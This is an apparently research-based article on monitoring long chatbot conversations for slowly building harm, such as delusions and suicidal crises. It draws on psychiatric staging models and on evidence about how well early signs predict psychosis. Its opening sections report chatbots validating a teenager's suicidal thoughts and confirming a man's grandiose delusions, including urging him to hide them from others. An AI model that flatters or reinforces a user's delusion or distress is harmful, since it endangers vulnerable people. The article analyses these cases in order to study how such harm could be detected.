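# Staged Warning States for Detecting Harmful Trajectories in Long AI Conversations

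## Harm that builds over many messages

After each message in a conversation, a staged warning system for chatbots would assign the conversation to one of several defined levels of concern between ordinary talk and crisis. The idea borrows from psychiatry, where clinicians describe some illnesses as progressing from raised risk through early symptoms to lasting disorder. The system is meant to detect harm that develops slowly, such as a delusion, a suicidal crisis or a dependence on the chatbot. These can grow over hundreds of messages, sometimes without any single message that would alarm a reader.

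Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using OpenAI's ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, according to the *Litigation Case Study* by the campaign group Center for Humane Technology. Over the following months he turned to it with his distress. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts (Morrin et al., 2026, *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*). His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him dangerous information (Claims Journal, 2025, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide*).

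Their complaint includes figures from OpenAI's moderation software, which scores content for risk. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, from Tech Policy Press, reports that the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. But the last image he sent scored 0%, according to the parents' account in Courthouse News. The *First Amended Complaint* says OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" the pattern of his decline.

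OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the court, the company argued that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The moderation counts are the parents' allegations. In July 2026, the Italian trade magazine Digitalic described the suit as headed for a jury (*Sycophancy*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reviewed eight new complaints against the company from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs, on a range of grounds.

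If the counts are right, the main failure in this case came after detection. Twenty-three messages scored above 90%, and a rule that acted on any one of them would have fired. But the software apparently had no way to carry those scores forward and treat the final image as the newest item in a long record rather than as a picture on its own.

### What clinicians mean by AI-associated delusions

Delusions raise a harder problem, because the early messages may look like enthusiasm. A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. "AI psychosis" is the popular name for cases in which delusions appear or intensify alongside sustained chatbot use. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the term is descriptive and not a formal diagnosis. The word "psychosis" fits only partly, because accounts of these cases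 mention hallucinations and disordered thinking far less often than delusions. *Chatbot psychosis* (Kumari and Otermans, 2026) lists the common themes as persecution, a world-changing discovery, a spiritual revelation and a romance with the chatbot.

In one Danish case, a psychiatrist was able to read the patient's full chat log. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, who had used ChatGPT for mundane tasks. Three months before he entered hospital, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. He found the answer so apt that he began writing far more. Over four weeks of exchanges, he developed a system of beliefs in which he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market, and thereby protect Europe from American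 tariffs. ChatGPT's replies confirmed these ideas, tied them to events in the news and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. His family noticed a change in him eight weeks before he was admitted. By the end, he was contacting politicians and had spent two days roaming the grounds of the national parliament. Seven months after discharge, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

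The log contained no sign that ChatGPT had flagged his state as concerning, even while he kept writing from the ward. The log shows what ChatGPT told him, but would not normally include internal risk scores like those in the California complaint. The hospital doctors had been unsure whether he had a short-lived psychotic disorder or a manic episode with psychotic symptoms, and had paid little attention to the chatbot. Reading the log months later made his grandiosity plain and settled the diagnosis as mania. This supports reading whole transcripts, though the reader was a psychiatrist who already knew the outcome.

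Other published cases involve possible causes besides the chatbot. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports new psychosis in a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother, but she was also short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages in which a chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. The messages started three months before she reached hospital. She also arrived with a low fever, a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia, and doctors investigated extensively for physical illness.

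### How often it happens, and whether chatbots cause it

Two searches of medical records give some idea of scale. The first searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients treated by the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. It looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that two of the researchers judged the notes on 38 patients to be compatible with harm from chatbot use: eleven with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, five with eating disorders, and the rest with problems such as mania or compulsions. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for instance to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's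 *New research*, because the search could find only what clinicians happened to write down.

In the second search, Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee reviewed records from December 2022 to April 2026. Of 215,712 patients who received mental health care, they classified 28 (0.013%) as having AI psychosis, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Three raters also judged the chatbot's role, using four categories from the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*: catalyst, amplifier, co-author and object. The chatbot amplified existing symptoms in 64% of cases and rarely set off new ones. About 61% of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded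 AI use. Most of the cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users. The rating system had not been clinically validated, and all the patients came from one centre.

The two counts are closer when they include only delusions, at about one patient in 4,900 in the Danish records and one in 7,700 in the Vanderbilt records. Both are probably too low, because clinicians seldom asked about chatbots. Both also cover only people already in psychiatric care, so neither gives a rate for chatbot users in general. The main figure for that wider group is OpenAI's own estimate that more than a million show signs of severe distress. Diel, Torous and colleagues note in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) that nobody outside the company has verified this estimate. John Torous, a psychiatrist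 in Boston and a co-author of that review, told the Harvard Gazette in *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that he had expected a wave of such patients in his clinic, but it never came. His experience is consistent with the record searches, because at one patient in several thousand, a single clinic would hardly notice these cases even if the worldwide total were large.

It remains unproven that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Diel and colleagues found only seven articles dealing mainly with AI psychosis among the 119 they included, and they describe the individual reports and lawsuits as neither representative nor causal evidence. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review of patients' use of chatbots, likewise concludes that the evidence can suggest mechanisms, such as sycophantic replies that reinforce a delusion, but cannot establish causation. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider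 the reverse equally plausible, that people who are already vulnerable start using chatbots intensively and then get worse. The man in the Danish log believes he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. His doctors agree, but they concede that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. At the time, he was finishing a thesis, a close relative was dying, and both his parents had just received serious diagnoses.

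Causation matters less for a warning system than for a court, because a monitor can work if a person's messages change as they get worse, whatever started the decline. But the cause affects what will help. If the chatbot's agreement reinforces the delusion, changing its replies should help. If the illness would have developed anyway and the chatbot isn't making it worse, the most a monitor can do is get the person to someone who can treat it.

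### The argument for judging whole conversations

Hamilton Morrin, a psychosis researcher at King's College London, and four co-authors have made the fullest argument for looking at the course of a conversation. Most chatbot safety tests score the final reply, often after one message or about five. Morrin and colleagues argue that harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, and that a grade at the end misses when the chatbot began validating the user and the user's certainty started to climb. Some harm also occurs even though every reply would pass a content filter. For example, a user may sleep less, withdraw from friends and think about little except the chatbot. Morrin and colleagues compare the present approach to an alcohol programme that reaches only people who are visibly jaundiced.

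The chatbot's own behaviour can also deteriorate as a conversation lengthens. In 2023, Microsoft found that its Bing chatbot was more likely to stray from the intended tone in long sessions, and it temporarily capped their length. A later analysis of over 200,000 simulated conversations found that language models performed worse over several turns than in a single one (a turn is one message, from the user or the chatbot). OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in longer conversations. In October 2025 it published a 40-turn test of how its models handle requests about suicide and self-harm. With the August 2025 version of GPT-5, the share of desirable replies fell as messages accumulated, while the October version was more stable. Weaker safeguards in long conversations strengthen the case for monitoring them, since the user's state and the safeguards may worsen together.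 The October result also suggests that developers can instead train the model itself to stay reliable, without a separate monitor.

Morrin and colleagues want evaluators to assess whole dialogues, report what happens turn by turn, and check short tests against long, realistic conversations. They also want researchers to measure how people fare afterwards, because a transcript alone doesn't reliably show someone's state of mind. They would keep checks on single messages, which they consider essential for acute hazards.

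The article is a viewpoint and reports no new experiment. Its claim that risk accumulates rests largely on press accounts, lawsuits and clinical reports, which favour dramatic cases with a long written record. The article mainly discusses testing chatbots before or outside real use. It suggests that the same measurements could inform live interventions, such as directing users to human support earlier, but warns that too many interruptions could drive users away. A system that monitors real people and acts on what it finds needs more evidence than a test does, because its mistakes affect those people.

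### From safe or unsafe to warning states

The simplest monitor is a per-turn classifier, which gives a risk label or score to one turn. If it only sorts each message into safe or unsafe, a user can send fifty messages that each fall just below the threshold, and the classifier will judge the fifty-first without taking the others into account. The proposal examined here would still score every turn, but it would combine the scores across turns to judge the trajectory, the course that risk takes over one conversation or several. That judgement would determine when the conversation moves between warning states, each with its own response and its own rules for entering and leaving it. A mild state might only make the chatbot less ready to agree, while a serious one might bring in a human.

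Any such monitor will make mistakes, and terms from medical testing help describe them. Suppose a test screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 are developing a delusion. The base rate, the share of people who have the condition, is 2%. The test flags 18 of the 20, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 90%. It leaves 882 of the other 980 people unflagged, so its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged, is also 90%.

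| | Developing a delusion | Not developing one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Most of the test's alarms are false, even though it does well on both measures. Only 18 of the 116 people it flags are true cases. This share, about 16%, is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends heavily on the base rate. If 200 of the 1,000 people were true cases instead of 20, the same test would flag 180 of them along with 80 others, and its PPV would rise to 69%. In ordinary chatbot use the base rate is probably well below 2%, which would put the PPV below 16%.

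Warning states could reduce this base-rate problem. A mild first state could select a smaller group of conversations in which harm is more common, and a stricter check could then run on that group. The gain depends on the second check using new evidence, because if it interprets the same ambiguous phrases in the same way, it will repeat the first check's mistakes.

Whether the proposal works depends on four questions. Do harmful conversations pass through stages, or do some people arrive already in crisis while others change overnight? If there are stages, can a monitor detect them from text, given that two people may write the same words in very different states of mind? Can a program add up many weak scores into a sound judgement without merely measuring how long someone has been talking? When the monitor acts, does it help the 18 more than it harms the 98?

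## How psychiatry divides illness into stages

Psychiatrists have argued for decades over whether mental illness develops in stages. Clinical staging means judging how far a patient's illness has progressed, to predict its likely course and choose a treatment. The idea comes from cancer medicine, where the stage describes how far a tumour has grown and spread. Surgery alone may be enough for a small tumour, but a cancer with the same diagnosis that has reached other organs needs very different treatment.

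Fava and Kellner proposed staging for psychiatry in 1993. It became influential after Patrick McGorry, a psychiatrist in Melbourne, and his colleagues published a model in *Clinical staging of psychiatric disorders* (2006). In *Clinical staging* (2007), McGorry, Purcell and colleagues argued that psychiatric diagnosis does little to guide treatment or predict outcome. The standard categories were based largely on people with long-standing illness in specialist care, so they fit poorly when a young person's symptoms are still changing. McGorry and his colleagues thought staging suits disorders that can become severe, tend to progress without treatment and respond better to early treatment. It can still apply when many cases clear up on their own, as long as others become chronic. *Integrated Mental Health Services for the Developmental Period (0 to 25 Years)* explains that the model also assumes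 early treatments can be gentler than later ones.

### The stages from 0 to 4

McGorry's model covered psychotic and severe mood disorders. Later versions extend it to other conditions and differ in detail, but most follow this outline:

| Stage | The person's condition |
|---|---|
| 0 | Raised risk, such as a family history of the illness, but no symptoms |
| 1a | Mild, non-specific distress, with slight or recent effects on study, work or friendships |
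| 1b | An attenuated syndrome, meaning a recognisable but weaker form of a disorder, with moderate or severe effects on daily life |
| 2 | A first episode of full disorder |
| 3 | Incomplete recovery, or one or more relapses |
| 4 | Severe illness that persists without remission |

Stage 1a covers distress that could lead to many different outcomes, while stage 1b covers distress that has begun to resemble a particular disorder. A student who sleeps badly and feels anxious most days would probably be at stage 1a. Starting to suspect that strangers were sending coded messages, while still being able to doubt it, would point to 1b. *Brain connectomes in youth at risk for serious mental illness* rules out 1a if a person has any attenuated psychotic symptom. McGorry and colleagues used a 100-point scale of overall functioning, on which people at stage 1b score below 70 and people in a first episode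 score between 30 and 50.

Clinicians assign the stage at the end of an assessment. *Neuropsychological profile according to the clinical stage of young persons* lists what they consider: current symptoms, characteristic mental features, the age at which the illness began and its course since, the worst symptoms and treatments so far, the present risk of harm, past suicide attempts, and functioning now compared with before. Rating scales guide the decision but do not determine it. Much of this information is history that a chatbot would know only if the user mentioned it.

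### The criteria for clinical high risk

Stage 1b includes clinical high risk (CHR) for psychosis, which some researchers call ultra-high risk. A person at CHR meets set criteria for raised risk but is not psychotic. Clinicians had long known that a period of early change, the prodrome, often comes before a first psychotic episode, but they could identify it with certainty only afterwards. In the 1990s, Alison Yung and colleagues in Melbourne wrote criteria that clinicians could apply in advance. A person can meet them by having attenuated psychotic symptoms, brief psychotic episodes that end within a set time, or an inherited or personality-related vulnerability combined with a marked decline in functioning.

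The field's two main interviews are the Comprehensive Assessment of At-Risk Mental States (CAARMS), developed by a group in Melbourne, and the Structured Interview for Psychosis-Risk Syndromes (SIPS), developed later by a group in New Haven, Connecticut. Their developers then combined the questions in a single interview, PSYCHS, which *Development of the PSYCHS* (Woods, Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. PSYCHS covers 15 "positive" symptoms, meaning symptoms that add something to ordinary experience. These are unusual beliefs such as paranoia and grandiosity, false perceptions, and disorganised speech.

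The interviewer scores each symptom from 0 to 6. Scores of 0 to 2 are not a concern, 3 to 5 is the risk range (moderate, marked, and severe but not psychotic), and 6 is psychotic. For a belief, the score depends mainly on its content and on how firmly the person holds it. Distress and interference with daily life count only when those two point to different scores. For example, when the content fits a 4 and the conviction a 5, the interviewer gives a 5 if either distress or interference is at that level or higher, and otherwise a 4. Woods and colleagues gave distress this minor role because depression or anxiety can cause it independently of the psychotic symptom. The interviewer does not rate distress for grandiosity. A monitor that relied on signs of distress could therefore miss someone like the Danish man who believed he could protect Europe from tariffs.

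The developers agreed on how to score symptoms but could not agree on who counts as high risk, so PSYCHS applies both sets of rules:

| Way of qualifying | CAARMS | SIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Attenuated psychotic symptoms | A score of 3–5 in the past year, either for over an hour on at least one day a month or on three or more days a week. A 6 can also qualify if the symptom is too infrequent to count as psychosis. | A score of 3–5 in the past month, at least weekly on average. A symptom must have begun or worsened in the past year. |
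| Brief psychotic episodes | A score of 6 in the past year, for over an hour on three or more days a week or at least daily, lasting less than a week. | A score of 6 in the past month, for at least several minutes on one day. A symptom must have begun or worsened in the past three months. |
| Genetic risk and functional decline | A parent, sibling or child with psychosis, or schizotypal personality disorder in the person, plus a 30% fall in functioning that lasts a month, or a year at a very low level. | The same family or personality criterion, plus a 30% fall in functioning over the past month compared with a year earlier. |

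Schizotypal personality disorder is a lasting pattern of odd beliefs, eccentric behaviour and difficulty with close relationships. Both sets of rules also exclude some alternative explanations. Under the CAARMS, at least one qualifying symptom must occur outside peak intoxication with a drug that can produce such experiences. Under the SIPS, no other disorder may explain the symptom better.

The CAARMS also multiplies a symptom's severity by its frequency, which is rated on a second scale from 0 to 6. A severe idea that lasts more than an hour about once a month scores 5 × 3 = 15. A moderate idea that lasts more than an hour every day scores 3 × 5, also 15. A single score is convenient, but it doesn't show whether a symptom is severe or frequent, which could matter to whoever has to respond.

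Under earlier versions of the CAARMS, people with psychotic symptoms qualified only if their functioning had fallen by 30% or had been very low for a year. The developers dropped this requirement for both symptom-based groups because they thought that some people need treatment before their lives deteriorate, and that waiting for the decline defeats the purpose of early help.

PSYCHS requires at least one symptom score of 6 to decide that someone has moved from high risk to a first psychotic episode, a step known as transition or conversion. The symptom must occur daily, or for at least an hour on three or more days a week, and must last a week unless the person starts or increases antipsychotic medication. An interviewer can waive these time requirements if the symptoms are imminently dangerous, including to the person's dignity or relationships.

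Small differences between the rules can change whether a person is classified as at risk or already psychotic. Fusar-Poli, Cappucciati and colleagues (2016), in *Towards a Standard Psychometric Diagnostic Interview for Subjects at Ultra High Risk*, applied earlier versions of the CAARMS and the SIPS to 212 people who had come to two English clinics. The two interviews gave 86% of them the same classification (not at risk, at risk or already psychotic), but the same clinician usually scored both, which probably raised the figure. Of the 25 people whom the CAARMS classified as at risk because of brief psychotic episodes, the SIPS classified 14 as already psychotic because their symptoms were dangerous or seriously disorganising.

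*Baseline Clinical Characterization of Participants in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia Program* reports a much wider gap in a recent international cohort, where about 99% of high-risk participants met the CAARMS criteria and only 34% met the SIPS criteria. Much of the gap probably comes from the SIPS rule that symptoms must be current and have begun or worsened recently. Designers of a conversation monitor would similarly have to choose whether it reacts to how alarming a user's messages are or to how much they have changed.

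### Four stages within the risk period

The CHR criteria define one broad risk state. Carrión and colleagues defined four stages around it, using data from 171 patients in the Recognition and Prevention Program. The review *The progress in the field of clinical staging for mental disorders* (Clarke, Soons and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of each group and a three-year follow-up. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) cites the conversion risks.

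| Stage | Symptoms | Patients | Conversion risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative symptoms only, such as withdrawal or loss of motivation | 46 | 6% |
| 2 | Moderate attenuated positive symptoms | 53 | 11% |
| 3 | Severe attenuated positive symptoms | 39 | 28% |
| 4 | Schizophrenia-like psychosis | 33 | 49% |

The risk rises with each stage, and Clarke and colleagues note that conversion also happened faster in the later stages. But the groups are small. The percentages correspond to roughly 3, 6, 11 and 16 people, so chance alone could explain the difference between the first two stages. The low risk in stage 1 also casts doubt on whether the prodrome begins with negative symptoms. In stage 4, positive symptoms have already reached psychotic intensity, so "conversion" there presumably means progression to a fuller psychotic disorder rather than a first experience of psychosis.

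These figures also compare different people. They suggest that someone with severe attenuated symptoms faces a higher risk than someone with moderate ones, but they don't show that patients usually move from stage 1 to 2 to 3. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used the four stages as a sequence when they wrote messages for simulated chatbot users with psychosis. That is a reasonable way to build a test, but because the researchers scripted the order, the simulations are not evidence that real users follow it.

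### What makes a stage more than a severity score

A band on a severity scale counts as a stage only if people in it face a different course of illness from people in the neighbouring bands and need a different treatment. McGorry and colleagues considered treatment the more important condition, because successful early treatment changes the outcome that the stage was supposed to predict.

Two studies of how patients progress support the division between stages 1a and 1b. In a study of young people in mental health care, 18 of 685 at stage 1a (2.6%) moved to a full disorder, against 176 of 1,370 at stage 1b (12.8%). *Transdiagnostic prevention in youth mental health, Part II* gives a median follow-up of 14 months for the 1b group. A smaller study of 114 people, which Clarke and colleagues also reviewed, found a sharper contrast, with 3% of those at 1a and 34% of those at 1b developing a full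 disorder within a year. But the risk at 1b was nearly three times as high in the second study as in the first, so a clinician can't judge from the stage alone how likely a person is to get worse.

A good severity score could pass this test too. Carrión's stages 2 and 3 differ only in how strong the same kind of symptom is, and a higher score would predict a higher risk without dividing patients into stages. Most of the supporting research has the same limitation. Of the 58 empirical papers in Clarke and colleagues' review, 47 examined what distinguishes patients at different stages, and they generally found worse symptoms, thinking or functioning in later stages, which a severity scale would also show.

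Only the treatment test would therefore justify stages, and there is little evidence on it. Clarke and colleagues found about ten papers that linked treatment to stage and none that tested whether using a staging model helps clinicians in practice. The treatment results also conflict. In bipolar disorder, intensive psychotherapy worked better for patients with fewer past episodes, as the model predicts, but the number of episodes did not predict how well patients responded to lithium or quetiapine, two standard drugs. In schizophrenia, the drug cariprazine helped more in the early years, but N-acetyl cysteine, a supplement tested as an add-on, seemed to help most with positive symptoms in people who had been ill for more than 20 years. A later section covers trials in people who are still at risk, which bear more directly on warning states.

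### Skipped stages, recoveries and other disorders

Many patients do not move through the stages in order. *The Staging Model in Psychosis and Preventive Interventions* (van der Gaag, Mei and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 78.3% of people had a prodrome before their first psychotic episode. About one in five had no known prodrome, though some of them may have had early symptoms that nobody recorded. *Toward Precision Psychiatry in Bipolar Disorder* points out that the 2006 model did not require every patient to pass through every stage. McGorry and colleagues also allowed clinicians to manage some patients as stage 4 from their first visit. A warning system would likewise need to allow users to skip stages, because a user may arrive already in crisis.

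Patients also move back to earlier stages. Among 595 patients with schizophrenia-spectrum disorders, 259 were at a later stage after three years, 242 at the same stage and 94 at an earlier one, according to Clarke and colleagues. In a French study, 42 patients went from stage 3 to stage 2 within a year. McGorry's model permits such reversals, but they make it unclear whether a stage describes a person's present condition or the history of the illness. If it records history, a patient who has relapsed cannot return to stage 2, because they cannot go back to having had only a first episode. Some apparent movement may also be disagreement between clinicians. *Is it possible to stage schizophrenia?* reports that agreement on the stage was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.75 after a short training course.

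This flexibility makes the model realistic but hard to disprove. Because the model allows patients to skip stages, stop at one or return to an earlier one, no single patient's history can count against it. Only averages across patients can, so the evidence on the course of illness and on treatment is especially important.

Critics such as Jim van Os and Sinan Guloksuz reject the boundaries themselves. They see psychotic experiences as a continuum that runs through the whole population, with no natural point at which risk becomes illness. Clarke and colleagues add that staging works best when doctors understand the underlying disease and can measure its progress, but psychiatry has no markers for doing this. Van der Gaag and colleagues, who include McGorry and Yung, reply that arbitrary boundaries can still be useful. Doctors chose the thresholds for prediabetes and diabetes, and those thresholds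 help them decide whom to treat. *Pluripotential Risk and Clinical Staging* argues that clinicians need a threshold to choose a course of action, even if symptoms vary continuously.

Van der Gaag and colleagues go further and argue that the onset of psychosis may be a real boundary. They describe symptoms as a network that usually settles after a disturbance but can reach a tipping point and shift abruptly to a new stable state. A person who might have wondered before the shift whether an odd experience came from drugs or lack of sleep is certain afterwards rather than doubtful. This account can explain why continuous symptoms sometimes produce a sudden change, but it complicates the case for early warning, because an abrupt change may leave little time in the intermediate stages. Its most useful prediction for a monitor is that a system nearing its tipping point recovers more slowly from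 each disturbance.

Early symptoms often lead to a different disorder from the one they suggest, and this objection has changed the field more than any other. In the study of young people in mental health care, 194 developed a full disorder. Only 47 of them had a psychotic disorder, while 86 had bipolar disorder and 61 had anxiety or depression. A staging model for psychosis alone would have classed most of them as never progressing.

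The transdiagnostic approach stages general risk first and lets the diagnosis become clearer later. One version, the Clinical High At-Risk Mental State (CHARMS), adds criteria for severe depression, mania and borderline personality disorder to those for psychosis. The 114-person study used these criteria, and 46% of those who met them were at risk of more than one disorder. Clinicians can then intervene early without guessing the eventual diagnosis, but they have more difficulty knowing what to offer. General support may suit almost anyone at stage 1, but treatment aimed at psychosis would be wrong for many of them.

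## How well early signs predict psychosis

Researchers have followed thousands of people at clinical high risk (CHR) to see who becomes psychotic. Their results show how much warning psychiatrists get under good conditions, when trained staff conduct a long, structured interview, usually with someone already seeking help. A chatbot monitor would have less information to work with.

### How many people make the transition

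The estimate based on the most people comes from *Probability of Transition to Psychosis in Individuals at Clinical High Risk* (Salazar de Pablo, Radua and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 130 studies. The studies covered 9,222 people, whose average age was 20. About one in seven had become psychotic after one year, and about one in four after three years. *A Clinical Perspective on Multidimensional Assessment of Clinical High-Risk States for Psychosis* cites a 2012 meta-analysis of 27 studies that found much higher rates.

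| Time since assessment | 2012 meta-analysis | 2021, pooled proportions | 2021, survival curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18% | 9% | 8% |
| 1 year | 22% | 15% | 14% |
| 2 years | 29% | 19% | 20% |
| 3 years | 36% | 25% | 27% |
| 4 years | – | 27% | 29% |
| 10 years | – | – | 35% |

The survival curves account for people who leave a study before it ends. The rate of new transitions did not level off until the fourth year, but the ten-year figure is based on only 114 people.

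Newer work has not improved on these estimates. *Familial high-risk (FHR) for severe mental illness in clinical high-risk for psychosis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 93 studies, puts the rate of transition to psychosis at 18.7% across all lengths of follow-up. Its four-year estimate of about 37% is almost uninformative because the range compatible with the data is 2% to 94%. The North American Prodrome Longitudinal Study (NAPLS) is now tracing 2,184 people who took part in its research between 1999 and 2018. *Predictors and Moderators of Long-Term Outcome of Persons at Clinical High Risk* reports that 18% of the first 504 had become psychotic, half of them after follow-up in the original studies ended. These results are preliminary, and people who agree to return may differ from those who don't.

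Risk also varies widely around the average within the high-risk group. *Improving the Detection of Individuals at Clinical Risk for Psychosis* (Fusar-Poli, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 85% of people at CHR qualify through attenuated symptoms, 10% through brief psychotic episodes and 5% through genetic risk with declining functioning. Half of those with brief episodes develop a lasting psychotic disorder within two years. Among those whose episodes are dangerous or seriously disorganising, 89% do so within five years. But under the SIPS, many of those people would already count as psychotic, so part of the apparent success in predicting their illness comes from where the CAARMS threshold for psychosis is set.

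### What happens to everyone else

Most people at CHR do not become psychotic in the years that researchers follow them, but many do not get well either. *Two-Year Clinical and Functional Outcomes of an Asian Cohort at Ultra-High Risk* (Chan, Abdin and colleagues, 2019) followed 255 young people under the care of a team in Singapore. After two years, 16.9% had become psychotic, 14.5% still had at-risk symptoms, 7.5% had developed another disorder, and the clinic had discharged 38.4% as recovered. In the longer NAPLS follow-up, 60% of former participants still had symptoms, and 70% of those who had not become psychotic had a mood disorder.

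Remission is often temporary. *Incidence, Prevalence, and Stability of Remission in Individuals With Clinical High Risk* (Seitz-Holland, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) used data from the third phase of NAPLS, which scheduled seven follow-up visits over two years. A person counted as in remission when all five positive symptoms scored below 3, the bottom of the risk range. Of the 614 people who came to at least one follow-up, 34% were in remission at some point, but only 26% were at their last visit. Of the 153 people seen again after a first remission, 54% were in remission at every later visit. People who had been in remission at more than one visit were much more likely to remain so.

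When remission also required reasonable everyday functioning, the share who ever remitted fell from 34% to 21%. A person can lose the symptoms that defined the risk and still struggle at work or school. Van der Gaag and colleagues cite a higher remission rate, 46% after two years, for at-risk people who had sought help, and contrast it with 84% for psychotic-like experiences in the general population. These experiences usually pass, which is one reason a monitor should not be quick to treat a single strange belief as the start of an illness.

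False positives therefore include people in very different situations. Someone who meets the criteria but never becomes psychotic may have been briefly unsettled, or may already have been depressed at the first interview. Help with depression would be useful to the second person even though the prediction of psychosis was wrong.

### Why the interview rules psychosis out better than in

Transition rates describe only the people who met the criteria. To judge how accurate the interview is, researchers also have to follow people who came to the same clinics but did not meet the criteria. In *At risk or not at risk*, Fusar-Poli, Cappucciati and colleagues (2015) found 11 such studies, with 2,519 people and an average follow-up of 38 months. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The interviews scored 0.90, about the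 same as other tests in preventive medicine.

*Prognostic accuracy and clinical utility of psychometric instruments* (Oliver, Arribas and colleagues, 2022), a larger update, lowered the estimate to 0.85. It pooled 20 clinical samples with 4,819 people, followed for an average of 34 months. The interview flagged 93% of those who later became psychotic (its sensitivity), but also 42% of those who did not (a specificity of 58%).

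Likelihood ratios show what those two numbers do to one person's risk. The positive ratio is the share of future cases that the interview flags, divided by the share of non-cases that it flags. The negative ratio makes the same comparison for people it leaves unflagged:

- Positive ratio: 0.93 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 2.2
- Negative ratio: 0.07 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.12

Each ratio multiplies a person's odds of becoming psychotic. In these clinics, 9.8% of people interviewed became psychotic, which is odds of about 0.11 to 1. Meeting the criteria raises the odds to about 0.24, a risk of 19%. Not meeting them lowers the odds to about 0.013, a risk of just over 1%. Oliver and colleagues' pooled estimates of these two risks are similar, at 19.7% and 1.5%. Meeting the criteria therefore roughly doubles the risk, and not meeting them cuts it to about a sixth or less.

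This imbalance is partly due to the criteria's low threshold. They include moderate suspicion and odd perceptions, so they catch most people on the way to psychosis, along with many others who have similar experiences for different reasons. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more cases. Oliver and colleagues argue that to solve this problem, clinicians need evidence beyond symptoms, such as genetic and environmental risk factors or tests of thinking.

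*Discriminative validity of Clinical High-Risk Status for Psychosis among help-seekers* (Raballo, Preti and Poletti, 2026), the newest comparison, pooled 14 studies with 4,477 people. It estimated that 14.7% of those who met the criteria became psychotic, against 1.6% of those who did not, almost a tenfold difference. This is consistent with a positive result only doubling the risk, because the tenfold figure compares people who met the criteria with those who did not, whose risk is very low, while the doubling compares them with everyone who came to the clinic. The doubling is more relevant to a clinician deciding whether to alarm a patient.

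### The same interview in a clinic and in the general population

Suppose clinicians interview 10,000 people at specialist clinics and another 10,000 drawn at random from the general population. In the clinics, 9.8% will become psychotic within about three years. For the general population, Fusar-Poli and colleagues' 2019 review gives a three-year rate of 0.43% in South London, which is high by international standards. If the interview keeps a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 58% in both places, the results are:

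| Per 10,000 people interviewed | Specialist clinics | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Will become psychotic | 980 | 43 |
| Flagged, and will become psychotic | 911 | 40 |
| Flagged, but will not | 3,788 | 4,182 |
| Missed | 69 | 3 |
| Risk if flagged (PPV) | 19% | 0.9% |
| Risk if not flagged | 1.3% | 0.05% |

In the clinics, about one flagged person in five becomes psychotic. In the general population, it is fewer than one in 100.

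The general-population column is too simple because a test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the people who take it. In the clinical samples, about 48% of people met the high-risk criteria. *The Mini-SIPS* cites a meta-analysis in which only 1.7% of young people in the general population met them. At that rate, the interview would flag about 170 of the 10,000 people instead of more than 4,000.

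Far fewer false alarms would mean missing most cases. Oliver and colleagues found that people who met the criteria were 8.2 times as likely to develop psychosis as those who did not. If that ratio also held outside clinics, the 170 flagged people would include only about 5 of the 43 future cases. The PPV would rise to about 3%, but sensitivity would fall from 93% to about 12%. Nobody knows whether the ratio holds outside clinics. Oliver and colleagues found just one non-clinical study, with 52 participants, seven of whom met the criteria.

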